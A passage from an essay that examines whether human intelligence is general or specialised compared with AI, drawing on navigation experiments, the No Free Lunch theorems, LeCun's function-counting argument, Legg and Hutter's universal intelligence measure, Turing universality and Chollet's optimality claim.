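People in this experiment were misled by the curvature of a sphere's two-dimensional surface, not by a fourth dimension. The experiment still supports Chollet's explanation more directly than the mazes do, because it suggests that the brain tracks movement as if the ground were flat. Kim and Doeller also describe an experiment in which other researchers raised rats in a spherical cage. When the rats moved to an ordinary flat enclosure, normal grid cells were missing on the first day but appeared within a few days, which suggests that the flat layout is largely built in and needs only a little experience to develop.

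Even so, people did better than chance in another task on the planet, where they had to find hidden animals whose locations they had learned. Over long distances they often set off in the wrong direction, but they stopped on average about 51° of arc from the target, compared with 90° for guessing. Kim and Doeller think people divide the sphere into small, nearly flat patches and join them together as needed. A simulated walker who joined the patches in the best way ended up less than 20° from distant targets. If this is right, people can use a system specialised for flat ground in places it does not fit.

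We also don't know how long the bias would last. Each person did the walking task only 28 times on the planet. The feedback was a smiling or frowning face, and the corridors stayed hidden, so people could not see that they were turning too far. Aflalo and Graziano's players learned their exact error after every maze and could practise for weeks. Nobody has given people the same feedback and practice on a sphere.

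Chollet is therefore right that people have a bias towards fewer dimensions, but "effectively unable" is too strong for four dimensions. Some people have learned some four-dimensional tasks in a few hours, although the samples are small and others failed. These experiments did not test his claim about more than four dimensions. A five-dimensional maze would have ten kinds of turn, but the rule for pointing back to the start would still work.

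Seeing in four dimensions is a better candidate for something people cannot learn, but the evidence for this is also weak. Ogmen and colleagues raise the possibility that people could acquire the ability only in early childhood, as with some other abilities. Participants in these studies were mostly college students, and the training lasted hours or weeks, so it is hard to infer from their failure to see a hypercube as they see a cube that people could never learn to.

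## Mathematical arguments that no mind is good at everything

Experiments can test people on only a few tasks, usually after a few hours of practice. Mathematical arguments can cover far more tasks. Several researchers in this dispute point out that no learner could do well on every conceivable problem, and that a brain could compute only a tiny share of all possible functions. But these arguments may also apply to every computer, in which case they cannot show that people are more specialised than machines.

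### No Free Lunch

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert published the first No Free Lunch theorems, which are about learning from examples. In 1997 he and William Macready proved similar theorems about search, where an algorithm looks for the best of many options. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) summarises the theorems as showing that all algorithms perform equally well if every problem is equally likely.

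A small example shows why. Suppose that red, blue and white berries grow on an island, and that each colour is either sweet or sour. A learner tastes a red berry and a blue one, then predicts how a white one will taste. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible islands. The table shows how three learners do on each. The repeater guesses that white will taste like blue, and the contrarian guesses the opposite. The chooser guesses like the repeater if red and blue tasted the same, and like the contrarian if they differed.

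| Red | Blue | White | Repeater | Contrarian | Chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sweet | sweet | sweet | right | wrong | right |
| sweet | sweet | sour | wrong | right | wrong |
| sweet | sour | sweet | wrong | right | right |
| sweet | sour | sour | right | wrong | wrong |
| sour | sweet | sweet | right | wrong | wrong |
| sour | sweet | sour | wrong | right | right |
| sour | sour | sweet | wrong | right | wrong |
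| sour | sour | sour | right | wrong | right |

Each learner is right on four of the eight islands, and no other learner could do better or worse. Whatever the first two berries taste like, two islands are still possible, one where the white berries are sweet and one where they are sour, so any guess is right on exactly one of them.

The same reasoning works for problems of any size. If there are N cases and each has a yes-or-no label, there are 2ᴺ ways to label them all. After a learner has seen m of the labels, 2ᴺ⁻ᵐ ways remain. For any unseen case, half of these label it yes and half label it no, so any guess about it is right in half of them.

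Algorithms also match in how often they do very well or very badly. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. There are 128 possible strategies and eight possible histories. Every strategy makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three others, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

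### Why the real world is different

If all eight islands are equally likely, no learner could predict the taste of the white berries, just as none could predict the coin-toss labels Servedio described. This is why Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that assuming all problems are equally likely can amount to assuming that learning is impossible.

Learners do differ when some problems are more likely than others. A learner's overall success is its average success across the problems, weighted by how likely each problem is. Suppose there is a 40% chance that all the berries are sweet and a 40% chance that all are sour, with the other six islands sharing the remaining 20% equally. The repeater is then right about 87% of the time and the contrarian about 13%.

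Chollet makes this reservation in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He accepts the theorem, but says the tasks that matter in our universe are not spread evenly over all possible problems, because the laws of physics make the universe a specialised environment. So the theorem does not settle his question of whether human intelligence is general in an absolute sense.

But an uneven spread of problems does not guarantee that human ways of thinking will succeed. Suppose the 40% chances belong instead to the two islands where the tastes alternate (sweet, sour, sweet on one and sour, sweet, sour on the other). The problems are just as unevenly spread as before, but now the contrarian is right 87% of the time and the repeater 13%. Wolpert points out that showing some problems are more likely than others is not enough to determine which algorithm to use. One also has to show that the algorithm suits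 the likely problems.

An algorithm's priors, which learning theorists call its inductive bias, make it suited to some problems. Evolution gives some reason to expect that human priors suit the world, since animals with badly wrong priors would have left fewer descendants. But this only explains why our priors would suit the problems our ancestors met.

### A preference for simple patterns

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that one bias works across a wide range of problems. They use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because hardly any description of them is shorter than the full list.

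Nearly all possible data are like the coin tosses. At most about one string of bits in 500,000 can be produced by a program 20 bits shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. So when the theorem treats all problems as equally likely, almost all of the problems it covers are patternless. Real data are very different. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on tables of real data and used them to compress the labels. For most of the tables, the compressed labels and the network together took up much less space than the original labels.

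Goldblum and colleagues also tested how much a learner's bias limits it to one kind of problem. They took networks designed for photographs, with a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, and trained them on tables of data about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. Each column became one pixel, so which pixels were neighbours was arbitrary. The networks still made good predictions about new cases. The researchers attribute nearly all of this success to a bias toward simple solutions, which the networks have in addition to their assumptions about images.

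Language models show the same preference even before training. When the researchers had untrained models generate sequences of ten symbols, simple repeating patterns came up far more often than they would by chance. Training on text strengthened the tendency.

None of this refutes the theorem. Wolpert complains that people who use this kind of mathematics against it are just assuming that some problems are more likely than others. Goldblum and colleagues would partly agree, since they say the theorem's assumptions do not match the real world and try to measure by how much. But their evidence comes from datasets that people thought worth collecting. In LeCun's example, the molecules of the gas might move in patterns humans cannot perceive. If people miss such patterns, they may collect data mainly where they can already see one, which could make real-world data look simpler and more alike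 than the world is.

Even if LeCun is right about this, machines may have similar blind spots. Yampolskiy cites work by Max Tegmark and colleagues, who attribute the success of neural networks partly to physics favouring unusually simple patterns. Yampolskiy infers that networks inspired by the brain do well in the same domains as people. If so, the theorem gives no reason to think that people are more specialised than these machines.

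### Can an AI escape by choosing among algorithms?

Goldblum and colleagues attribute another version of the theorem to Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. In this version, which does not average over problems, for every learner that sees only a limited number of examples, there is some task on which it will probably do badly and another learner will do perfectly. The other learner may have the right answer built in.

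This is very close to Yampolskiy's test of whether another agent could learn something that the agent being tested could not, except that he does not limit the number of examples. If people fail his test because of a theorem like this one, so does every machine, as with the random table.

The No Free Lunch theorems apply even to an AI agent that contains many algorithms and chooses among them. Yampolskiy writes that this ability would exempt the agent, but a system that picks a method and then applies it is itself an algorithm, because it turns what it has seen into a guess about what it hasn't. The chooser in the table is an example. It contains both the repeater and the contrarian, checks which of them would have predicted the blue berry from the red one, and uses that one for the white. As a result, it always guesses that white will taste like red, and it is still right on only four islands.

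Wolpert makes the same point with two scientists who have the same set of algorithms. Both test the algorithms on part of the data, but the first uses whichever does best, a method called cross-validation, and the second uses whichever does worst. If every problem is equally likely, both scientists do equally well on average. Preferring the first requires assuming that, in the real world, methods that have worked so far will tend to keep working.

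In a world with patterns, choosing does help. The chooser is right about 87% of the time both when the berries usually taste alike and when their tastes usually alternate, while the repeater and the contrarian each do well in only one of these cases. But the chooser is right only 13% of the time when the first two berries usually taste the same and the third differs.

Choosing also works on a large scale. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that someone could pick the best of 100 million models using 20,000 test examples, and that the chosen model's error on new cases of the same kind would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error. Yampolskiy's point about how a machine could become more versatile is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't exempt the machine from the theorem. People can also switch methods, for example when they notice that their usual way of drawing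 a route is bad for finding long ones.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem more consistently, because they apply it to machines. They argue that no single algorithm is best for every problem, so nobody can build an AGI if the definition requires it to do everything computable. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it spread that energy over infinitely many. This second argument assumes that every task needs its own share of the energy. But a person who learns to read does not have to learn again for each book, and the patterns that Goldblum and colleagues found across unrelated datasets suggest that machines can also reuse what they learn across tasks.

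The theorem is also the basis for Hassabis's concession, reported by The Decoder, that finite systems must specialise to some extent. He and LeCun disagree about how much they must specialise, which the theorem does not quantify.

### Counting the functions a brain could compute

LeCun tried to supply one in December 2025, in a reply to Hassabis. He compared the number of functions a brain could compute with the number of possible functions of the signals in one optic nerve. He treated each of the nerve's roughly one million fibres as either active or inactive, and asked how many yes-or-no questions there could be about the pattern they form, such as whether it contains a face.

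With two fibres, there are four patterns: both active, both inactive, or only one of the two active. A yes-or-no function gives an answer for each pattern, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions. In general, n fibres have 2ⁿ patterns and 2^(2ⁿ) functions. A million fibres have 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits, and 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. (When LeCun made this argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, he gave the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, which is only the number of patterns.)

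LeCun assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and allows 32 bits for the strength of each. That makes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits in total, so the synapses have at most 2^(3.2×10¹⁵) different settings. Each setting computes at most one function of the nerve's signals, so a brain could compute at most one in every 2^(2^1,000,000 − 3.2×10¹⁵) possible functions. Subtracting 3.2 × 10¹⁵ barely changes the exponent, because 2^1,000,000 has 301,030 digits and 3.2 × 10¹⁵ has only 16. LeCun's estimate also favors the brain, since it is eight times the upper bound that Zheng and Meister gave for the brain's storage.

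The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to computers. A machine with S bits of memory has at most 2ˢ settings, so it needs at least 2ⁿ bits to compute every function of n fibres. By LeCun's figure for its storage, a brain would have enough for 51 fibres. Each additional fibre doubles the memory needed, so even a computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe would have enough for only 265 fibres, which is also far short of a million.

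The computer can still compute vastly more functions than the brain can, but that number depends on a system's storage, not on whether it can learn anything useful. A large disk full of random numbers would rank above a small disk holding the world's best chess program by the same measure.

Almost all the functions in LeCun's count are also patternless. Computing one would require a table with a separate entry for nearly every input pattern, like the random table that no person could memorise but vastly longer. Far fewer functions have short descriptions. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ can be described in under 1,000 bits, and the brain has more than enough settings for all of them. Some may still take people too long to compute or learn, but the count cannot show this.

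Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions, but the same is true of anything anyone could build. LeCun's remark about structure that people are not wired to perceive is more interesting, because it concerns functions that have a pattern. To support it, he would need an example of a pattern that some other system could learn and people could not.

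### The scrambled optic nerve

LeCun's thought experiment about the optic nerve is an attempt at a mathematical argument. He called it a "quasi-mathematical demonstration" on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He imagines cutting the nerve and inserting a device that connects each fibre from the eye to a randomly chosen fibre on the brain's side. The connections never change, so the brain receives every signal it received before, but in the wrong place. LeCun thinks that even someone who had the operation in infancy would never learn to see as well as people normally do.

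His reason is that most connections between cells in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles vision, are short. Fibres from neighbouring points in the eye normally end close together there, which makes it easy to detect an edge, for instance, by comparing adjacent points. After the scrambling, signals from adjacent points would arrive at cells that are far apart and not directly connected.

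The scrambling does not destroy any information. A complete list of where each fibre should go would need about 20 bits per fibre, or 2.5 megabytes, far less than any estimate of what the brain can store. A learner would not need the list, because the signals contain clues to it. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so two fibres that tend to become active together probably come from nearby parts of the eye.

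Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2007) showed in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* that a computer can use this clue to work out roughly where each pixel belongs after someone has shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. Their program measured how similarly each pair of pixels varied across many images, then looked for a flat arrangement that put similar pixels close together. About a thousand images were enough to recover the approximate layout of about a thousand pixels.

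A network doesn't need to recover the layout of a shuffled image if every unit in its first layer receives every pixel. The order of the pixels makes no difference to such a network, so it learns from shuffled images as well as from normal ones. However, it usually needs more examples of normal images than a network that assumes neighbouring pixels belong together. That assumption helps a network learn from normal images but makes it harder to learn from shuffled ones. LeCun compares the visual cortex to a network with this assumption, so his argument applies to some machines as well as to people. The results of Goldblum and colleagues suggest that such a network can still learn when the assumption is false, because their image networks learned from tables in which adjacency meant nothing.

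Whether a brain could adapt depends on how far it can rearrange its connections. During normal development, chemical signals guide the fibres to roughly the right place, and activity then helps refine the map. Neighbouring cells in the eye fire together even before the eye begins to see, which helps the brain sort their fibres. Le Roux's program did something similar, but the brain makes these adjustments over short distances, whereas LeCun's device would send neighbouring fibres to opposite ends of the map.

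Nobody has done LeCun's experiment, but biologists have rearranged animals' senses in less drastic ways. In the 1940s Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of newts and frogs and turned their eyes upside down. The fibres grew back to their original targets, so the animals saw the world upside down. They lunged in the wrong direction for food and never learned to correct the mistake.

Mammals can be more flexible, at least early in life. Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the pathway that normally serves hearing. Cells in the hearing area came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In a test by Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur (2000), ferrets with this wiring responded to lights as sights rather than sounds, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

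People can also learn to use an image that reaches them through another sense. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a chair that turned the image from a camera into a pattern of vibrations on the sitter's back. Blind people learned to recognise objects with it. But in this experiment, as with the ferrets and the people who learned to ride a bicycle in upside-down glasses, neighbouring points in the image mostly stayed next to each other. The ferrets and people only had to adapt to signals that arrived in an unusual place or the wrong way up, which is much easier than adapting to signals in a random order.

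LeCun's prediction is therefore probably right, though the evidence is indirect. If so, the scrambled nerve is a better example for Yampolskiy than the random table, because a machine can learn to use the pattern in scrambled images. It doesn't meet his strictest standard, however, because someone with a scrambled nerve would not be completely blind. They could presumably still tell day from night, since scrambling wouldn't change the total amount of activity in the nerve.

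The operation also tests the wiring of the visual cortex more than it tests what a person can work out. A fairer test of human thought would leave the nerve alone and show people pictures on a screen, all shuffled in the same way. With enough practice they might learn to recognise some of them. To unscramble new ones as Le Roux's program did, they would have to compare the brightness of nearly half a million pairs of pixels across many pictures. Each comparison is easy, but probably no one could keep track of so many without writing them down.

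### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The No Free Lunch theorem treats all problems as equally likely, and LeCun's count gives every function the same weight. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence covers an infinite range of environments but gives simple ones more weight. It puts into mathematics a verbal definition of intelligence that they distilled from about 70 others, as Chollet recounts. The formula is

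Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ.

The agent, π, is a rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The environment might be a game of chess, with a reward for winning, or a maze with food at the end. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that needs 20 bits counts about a thousand times as much as one that needs 30. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

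The weights prevent the tie that No Free Lunch would produce, because an agent that does well in simple environments scores higher than one that does well only in complicated ones. But nobody can calculate a score, since no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of everything. Goldfeder and colleagues also reject the measure as a goal for AI, arguing that no system with finite resources could do well in so many environments.

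A further problem affects comparisons between people and machines. The length of a program depends on the programming language or, in the theorists' terms, on the reference machine that runs it. For many purposes this hardly matters, because a program in one language can run in another with the help of an interpreter, so changing the language never changes an environment's complexity by more than the length of an interpreter. But the formula turns differences in length into powers of two. If the interpreter is 100 bits long, an environment's weight can change by a factor of about 10³⁰.

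Changing the language can reverse a ranking. Suppose Ann scores 0.9 in a maze and 0.2 in a trading game, while Bob scores 0.3 in the maze and 0.8 in the game. In a language where the maze takes 10 bits and the game takes 13, the maze has eight times the game's weight. If the game's weight is 1, Ann's total is 8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 7.4 and Bob's is 8 × 0.3 + 0.8 = 3.2. In a language where the maze takes 13 bits and the game takes 10, the weights are swapped, so Ann's total is 2.5 and Bob's is 6.7. The full measure includes infinitely many other environments, but a language that makes these two short enough can give them most of the weight.

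Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any agent a computer program could imitate, even one that never does anything, there is a reference machine on which the agent's score is as close to the maximum as one likes. One can get such a machine by choosing a language in which a particular environment has a very short program. That environment gives high rewards for doing exactly what this agent does and gives no reward ever again after any other action. Leike and Hutter also showed that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on one reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

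One could reject a language with such an environment built in as a cheat, and instead choose one with very few basic instructions. This would rule out the most extreme cases, but there is no agreed test of which language is most natural, and even modest differences between simple languages can change the weights a great deal.

Yampolskiy claims that, on Legg's definition of intelligence, AI was already smarter than any human in 2020. He describes the definition as average performance across all possible problems. If every problem counts equally, the No Free Lunch theorem implies that AI and humans tie. If simple problems count for more, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, the result depends on the choice of language, or reference machine, and he does not name one.

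Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards what one of them does and punishes the other. Even an AI that beat people at every task anyone cared about would do worse than a person in an environment that rewarded only a particular human mistake. This undermines one way he might avoid the difficulty, which is to suppose an AI that did at least as well as people at everything and so could not score lower than they do in any language. He does imagine a single agent that combines the skills of many programs, but the proof applies to that agent too.

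In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes that claims about general intelligence have no definite meaning until someone states which tasks they cover, how likely each task is, what counts as success, and what resources the agent may use. Even then, a small change in how likely the tasks are can make an agent fail. Majumdar says that humans do not satisfy any formal notion of generality, because their abilities depend on the tasks they have adapted to. But on this account no agent could be general independently of the tasks chosen, so a comparison between people and machines has to begin with a choice of tasks, which the mathematics does not determine.

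## Whether pen, paper and computers remove the limits

A comparison between people and machines depends on the tasks and on the tools each may use. Yampolskiy judges people without computers. Hassabis defends human generality by asking what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory, and the simplest way for a person to get more memory is to write things down.

### Turing's account of calculation

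In the 1930s, a computer was a person who calculated for a living. Alan Turing's 1936 paper describes how such a person works. They write symbols on squared paper, one to a square. They can tell only a limited number of symbols apart and take in only a few squares at a glance. Their next step depends on what they see and on their "state of mind", Turing's term for the point they have reached in the procedure.

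Turing then imagined a machine that works in the same way, with a tape of squares and a finite table of rules. At each step it reads one square. The rule for that symbol and the machine's current state determines what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. The following rules add one to a binary number, starting from its last digit:

- On a 1, write 0, move one square left and apply the rules again.
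- On a 0, write 1 and stop.
- On a blank square, write 1 and stop.

Given 1011, which is eleven, the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to a 1. The result is 1100, or twelve.

Turing machines with longer tables of rules can multiply, sort a list or play chess. Nobody has found a step-by-step procedure that a person could follow but no such machine could, and most computer scientists believe there is none, a claim known as the Church–Turing thesis. Turing also showed that a single universal machine can do the work of all the others, because it can read another machine's rules from its tape and apply them.

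A person can do this too, and it takes very little mental capacity. They look at one symbol, find the rule, change the symbol and move along. They don't need to remember their place because, as Turing noted, they could stop after any step, forget everything, and carry on later from a note of instructions. In 1948 he wrote that a person with paper, a pencil, a rubber and strict discipline is in effect a universal machine.

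Paper is essential because a brain has only finite storage. After two years of training, Faloon could repeat 82 digits. Everyone has some such limit, but a person who can write the digits down is limited only by the amount of paper. Real computers also have finite storage, so strictly speaking a laptop is universal only if someone keeps adding disks.

### From computing to learning

Hassabis relied on this theory in his reply to LeCun. In a post quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that brains and AI foundation models (large networks trained on very broad data) are "approximate Turing Machines". He concluded from this that they could in principle learn anything computable.

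That is a bigger claim than Turing's, because a learner has to find the procedure from examples rather than follow one that already exists. No learner that follows a program can do this for every computable pattern, even with unlimited time. Suppose a learner predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. Someone with a copy of its program can run it to see each prediction, then write down the opposite digit. The resulting sequence is computable, but the learner gets every digit wrong.

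It is true, though, that a learner can eventually predict a sequence without mistakes if it knows how much time the program behind the sequence may take to produce each digit. The learner can list all possible programs, cross off any that runs over time or gets a digit wrong, and predict with the first one left. Eventually that will be a correct program. A person with unlimited paper, time and patience could do the same, so Hassabis's point holds with this added condition.

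### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they could come to understand anything that can be explained at all. According to the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Humans As Universal Turing Machines*, a short summary of his view, brains differ only in processing power and storage, and people have been adding to both since they invented numbers and writing. The part of his argument that depends on computation runs roughly as follows:

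1. A universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process.
2. Any mind, however advanced, is a physical process.
3. A person with enough paper and time is a universal computer.
4. Therefore a person could work through every step of any other mind's thinking.

The first premise is a claim about physics that Deutsch defended in a 1985 paper. It is plausible because no known physical process violates it, but nobody has proved it.

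Deutsch distinguishes computing from explaining, since a laptop is a universal computer but does not produce explanations. He thinks people also have a creative ability to produce them, which they seem to have acquired in a single jump. He guesses that any true AI would have the same ability and would therefore be a person, no higher or lower in kind than a human.

In the blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. His argument rests on computation alone. Machines with a fixed, finite memory are weaker than Turing machines, but there is no similar jump in computing power above Turing machines. Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, though some are much slower. Aaronson infers that people could follow the history made by minds ten thousand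 times faster than their own, but only "in extreme slow motion".

At that ratio, a person would need nearly three hours to follow one second of the faster mind's thought, and 27 years to follow a day of it. Someone who lived to 120 would not get to the end of the first week. (In the same post, Aaronson guessed that human-level AI was centuries or millennia away. Aaronson has since said that his views on AI risk have evolved, but the ceiling does not depend on them.)

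### Seven thousand years of arithmetic

Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors reply that this argument misses the point, because real people have limited time, memory and attention. They think it is "far from an obvious fact" that brains are approximately universal, but they are willing to grant it. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar objection to Deutsch. Two computers can both be universal even though one is more capable because it has far more memory and speed.

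Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), each with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, means filling in a third table of the same size. Each of its 4 million entries is the sum of 2,000 products, so the job takes 8 billion multiplications and about as many additions. An ordinary laptop can finish in under a second. A person who did one multiplication and one addition every ten seconds, for eight hours a day, would need about 7,600 years.

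Many people could share this job. The Earth's population is a little over 8 billion, so if everyone did one multiplication, they would finish that part in about ten seconds. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony did something like this on a small scale, when he had several dozen people produce huge tables of logarithms. Most of them needed only to add and subtract. But some calculations don't divide up so well. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed puzzles in which every step starts from the result of the previous one, so extra workers hardly help.

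Aaronson himself later argued that resources matter. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), he granted that the difference between 10 and 20 seconds is a matter for engineers, but argued that the difference between 10 seconds and an unimaginably long time is not. A procedure that takes too long for anyone to finish is of little use, even if every step is easy.

LeCun's objection therefore holds if people have only pencil and paper. Turing's result shows that people and computers differ only in how much they can compute, but that difference can determine whether a task ever gets done. LeCun's objection is much weaker if people may use the laptop, because the multiplication then takes them a second too, plus the time to type in the instruction.

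### Following rules without understanding them

Someone can carry out a computation without knowing what it is for. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes as the book instructs, and passes back answers that seem to come from a fluent speaker. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding, since the person follows one perfectly without understanding any Chinese.

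Searle used the Chinese room to attack a view about computers, but it is also relevant to Deutsch's argument. A person could work through every step of a superior mind's reasoning and, like the person in the room, not understand it. To a lesser degree, the same was true of De Prony's workers, who could produce correct logarithms without knowing the mathematics behind them.

A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole system of person, book and paper understands Chinese, even though the person does not. Even if this reply succeeds against Searle, it does not help show that people could understand everything, because it attributes the understanding to the system, not to the person.

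The room would also be extremely slow. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each of them for every word or part of a word it produces. Doing this by hand, at ten seconds per pair of operations, would take about 32,000 years of nonstop work for one word. Our intuition that nobody in the room understands anything may come partly from how slow and scattered the process is.

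Deutsch can answer that people need not follow rules blindly. They can stop, ask why a step works, and look for a shorter route to the same result, as mathematicians do with long proofs. This often succeeds, but Turing's result does not guarantee that it always will. So the theory of computation supports Deutsch's claim that people could reproduce the results of any other mind, given enough resources, but does not by itself support his claim that they could understand those results.

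The distinction matters less for Yampolskiy, because most of his tasks require only a correct answer. Someone who gets the right product using a method they learned at school can multiply, even if they don't know why the method works.

### Very simple universal devices

If universality were enough to make something a general intelligence, a system as simple as Rule 110 would qualify, though nobody thinks it is intelligent. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each black or white, that all change together according to two rules. A white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Otherwise a cell stays as it is. Matthew Cook proved that this system is universal, which means that with the right starting pattern and enough room, it can carry out any computation that a laptop can.

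Universality therefore cannot distinguish intelligent systems from unintelligent ones. Hassabis could reply that he was talking about systems that learn. A row of cells does nothing useful until someone has worked out a starting pattern that encodes the right program, and that is the hard part. People can both write and run programs, and they can learn a new procedure from a few sentences.

The second of these abilities also separates people from dogs. Nobody can give a dog a page of instructions and have it carry them out, even though an engineer might in principle be able to build a universal computer from nerve cells like the billions in a dog's brain. Generality depends on whether the animal as a whole can follow an arbitrary procedure. As far as anyone knows, only humans can, which supports Hassabis's comparative claim that human brains are extremely general.

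### Who gets the credit

Anyone who counts the laptop's work as human ability has to explain why the person should get the credit. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed a test, using the example of two people who want to go to a museum. Inga, who has a normal memory, remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook, looks it up. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, consults it without hesitation and trusts what he finds there, just as Inga relies on her memory.

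In *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?*, Oberbrunner (2026) reports that Chollet made a broader claim in 2017, that most of our intelligence lies in our civilisation rather than in individual brains, and summed it up as "We are our tools". The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* likewise describes human intelligence as collective, because even the best scientists depend on a shared language and methods and on the work of earlier generations.

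History suggests that multiplying two 100-digit numbers on paper depends on writing and on methods learned from other people, as well as on the brain. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and writing for only about 5,000, so for nearly all that time nobody could have done it, although people's brains were much the same as ours. A person alone on an island from birth would be very unlikely to invent long multiplication.

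Still, the brain must deserve much of the credit, because the same culture does far less for other animals. In the twentieth century, several American psychologists raised chimpanzees in their homes. Some of the chimpanzees learned more than a hundred signs, but none learned to read a book or do long multiplication, as human children who grow up in such homes do.

AI systems also depend heavily on human culture because they learn from text that people wrote. If a comparison requires people to give up their books and calculators, it is unclear why a machine should keep what it learned from human writing. Conversely, Oberbrunner argues that if intelligence comes from a society and its tools, large numbers of AI agents working together could form a society too.

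The comparison also becomes worthless if the rules allow too many tools. If a person may use any machine, they can use the AI system they are competing with and match it on every task by passing on its answers. Nothing that a machine can learn would then be human-unlearnable, even though the person contributed only a question. A useful comparison has to allow some tools and exclude others. Paper is easy to allow, because the person still does all the work. A program that someone writes for a particular problem is harder to classify, since the machine does the calculating but the person had to find the method.

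### Chollet's claim that people are near the optimum

Chollet has since claimed that external tools play a large role. In a social media post from April 2026 or earlier, quoted by Alex Towell, he criticised people who treat intelligence as having no upper limit, like height. He wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and that increasing it is more like making a ball rounder than building a taller tower, since further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly round.

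The ratio measures how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations, which is close to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell reports Chollet's view that people are already near the limit. Machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but Chollet regards these as separate from intelligence and thinks people can also get most of them through "externalized cognitive tools".

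If he is right, then a person with a good computer is already close to the best intelligence possible, and superintelligence, an intellect far beyond humans in nearly all domains, would have to come from speed and memory. The evidence for this is thin. Towell mentions that people score about 85% on ARC, Chollet's own test, which asks the solver to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. But Chollet deliberately built ARC around priors like those people are born with, so a high score shows that people learn efficiently when a problem suits their priors.

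Another piece of evidence is how little people need to read and hear. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person meets about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) by adulthood, while the leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. This is good evidence that people learn more efficiently from language than those models do, though people also learn by seeing and touching, and the models learn about many more subjects. But it doesn't show how close people come to the most efficient learning possible.

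Other results count against Chollet's view. Forecasters became more accurate after brief training, so they had not been making the best use of what they knew. People who walked on a small virtual planet kept turning as if it were flat. Hector Zenil of King's College London, interviewed in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction. This is the same kind of optimum, and he places people below it, though by definition rather than measurement.

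Learning efficiency is also probably not separate from speed and memory. Towell identifies Chollet's optimum with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can run it in full, but a small version shows the difficulty. Suppose a learner knows that one of 1,024 rules produces a sequence of 0s and 1s, and always predicts the digit that most of the remaining rules give next. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner can make at most ten mistakes. With 2⁵⁰ possible rules, it can make at most 50.

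That is extremely efficient, but the learner has to consult about 10¹⁵ rules before its first prediction, which would take a person checking one a second 36 million years. Getting the most out of a small amount of data requires a lot of computation here, so a faster learner with more memory can also have a better conversion ratio. If a person handed the work to a computer, the computer would be doing the learning.

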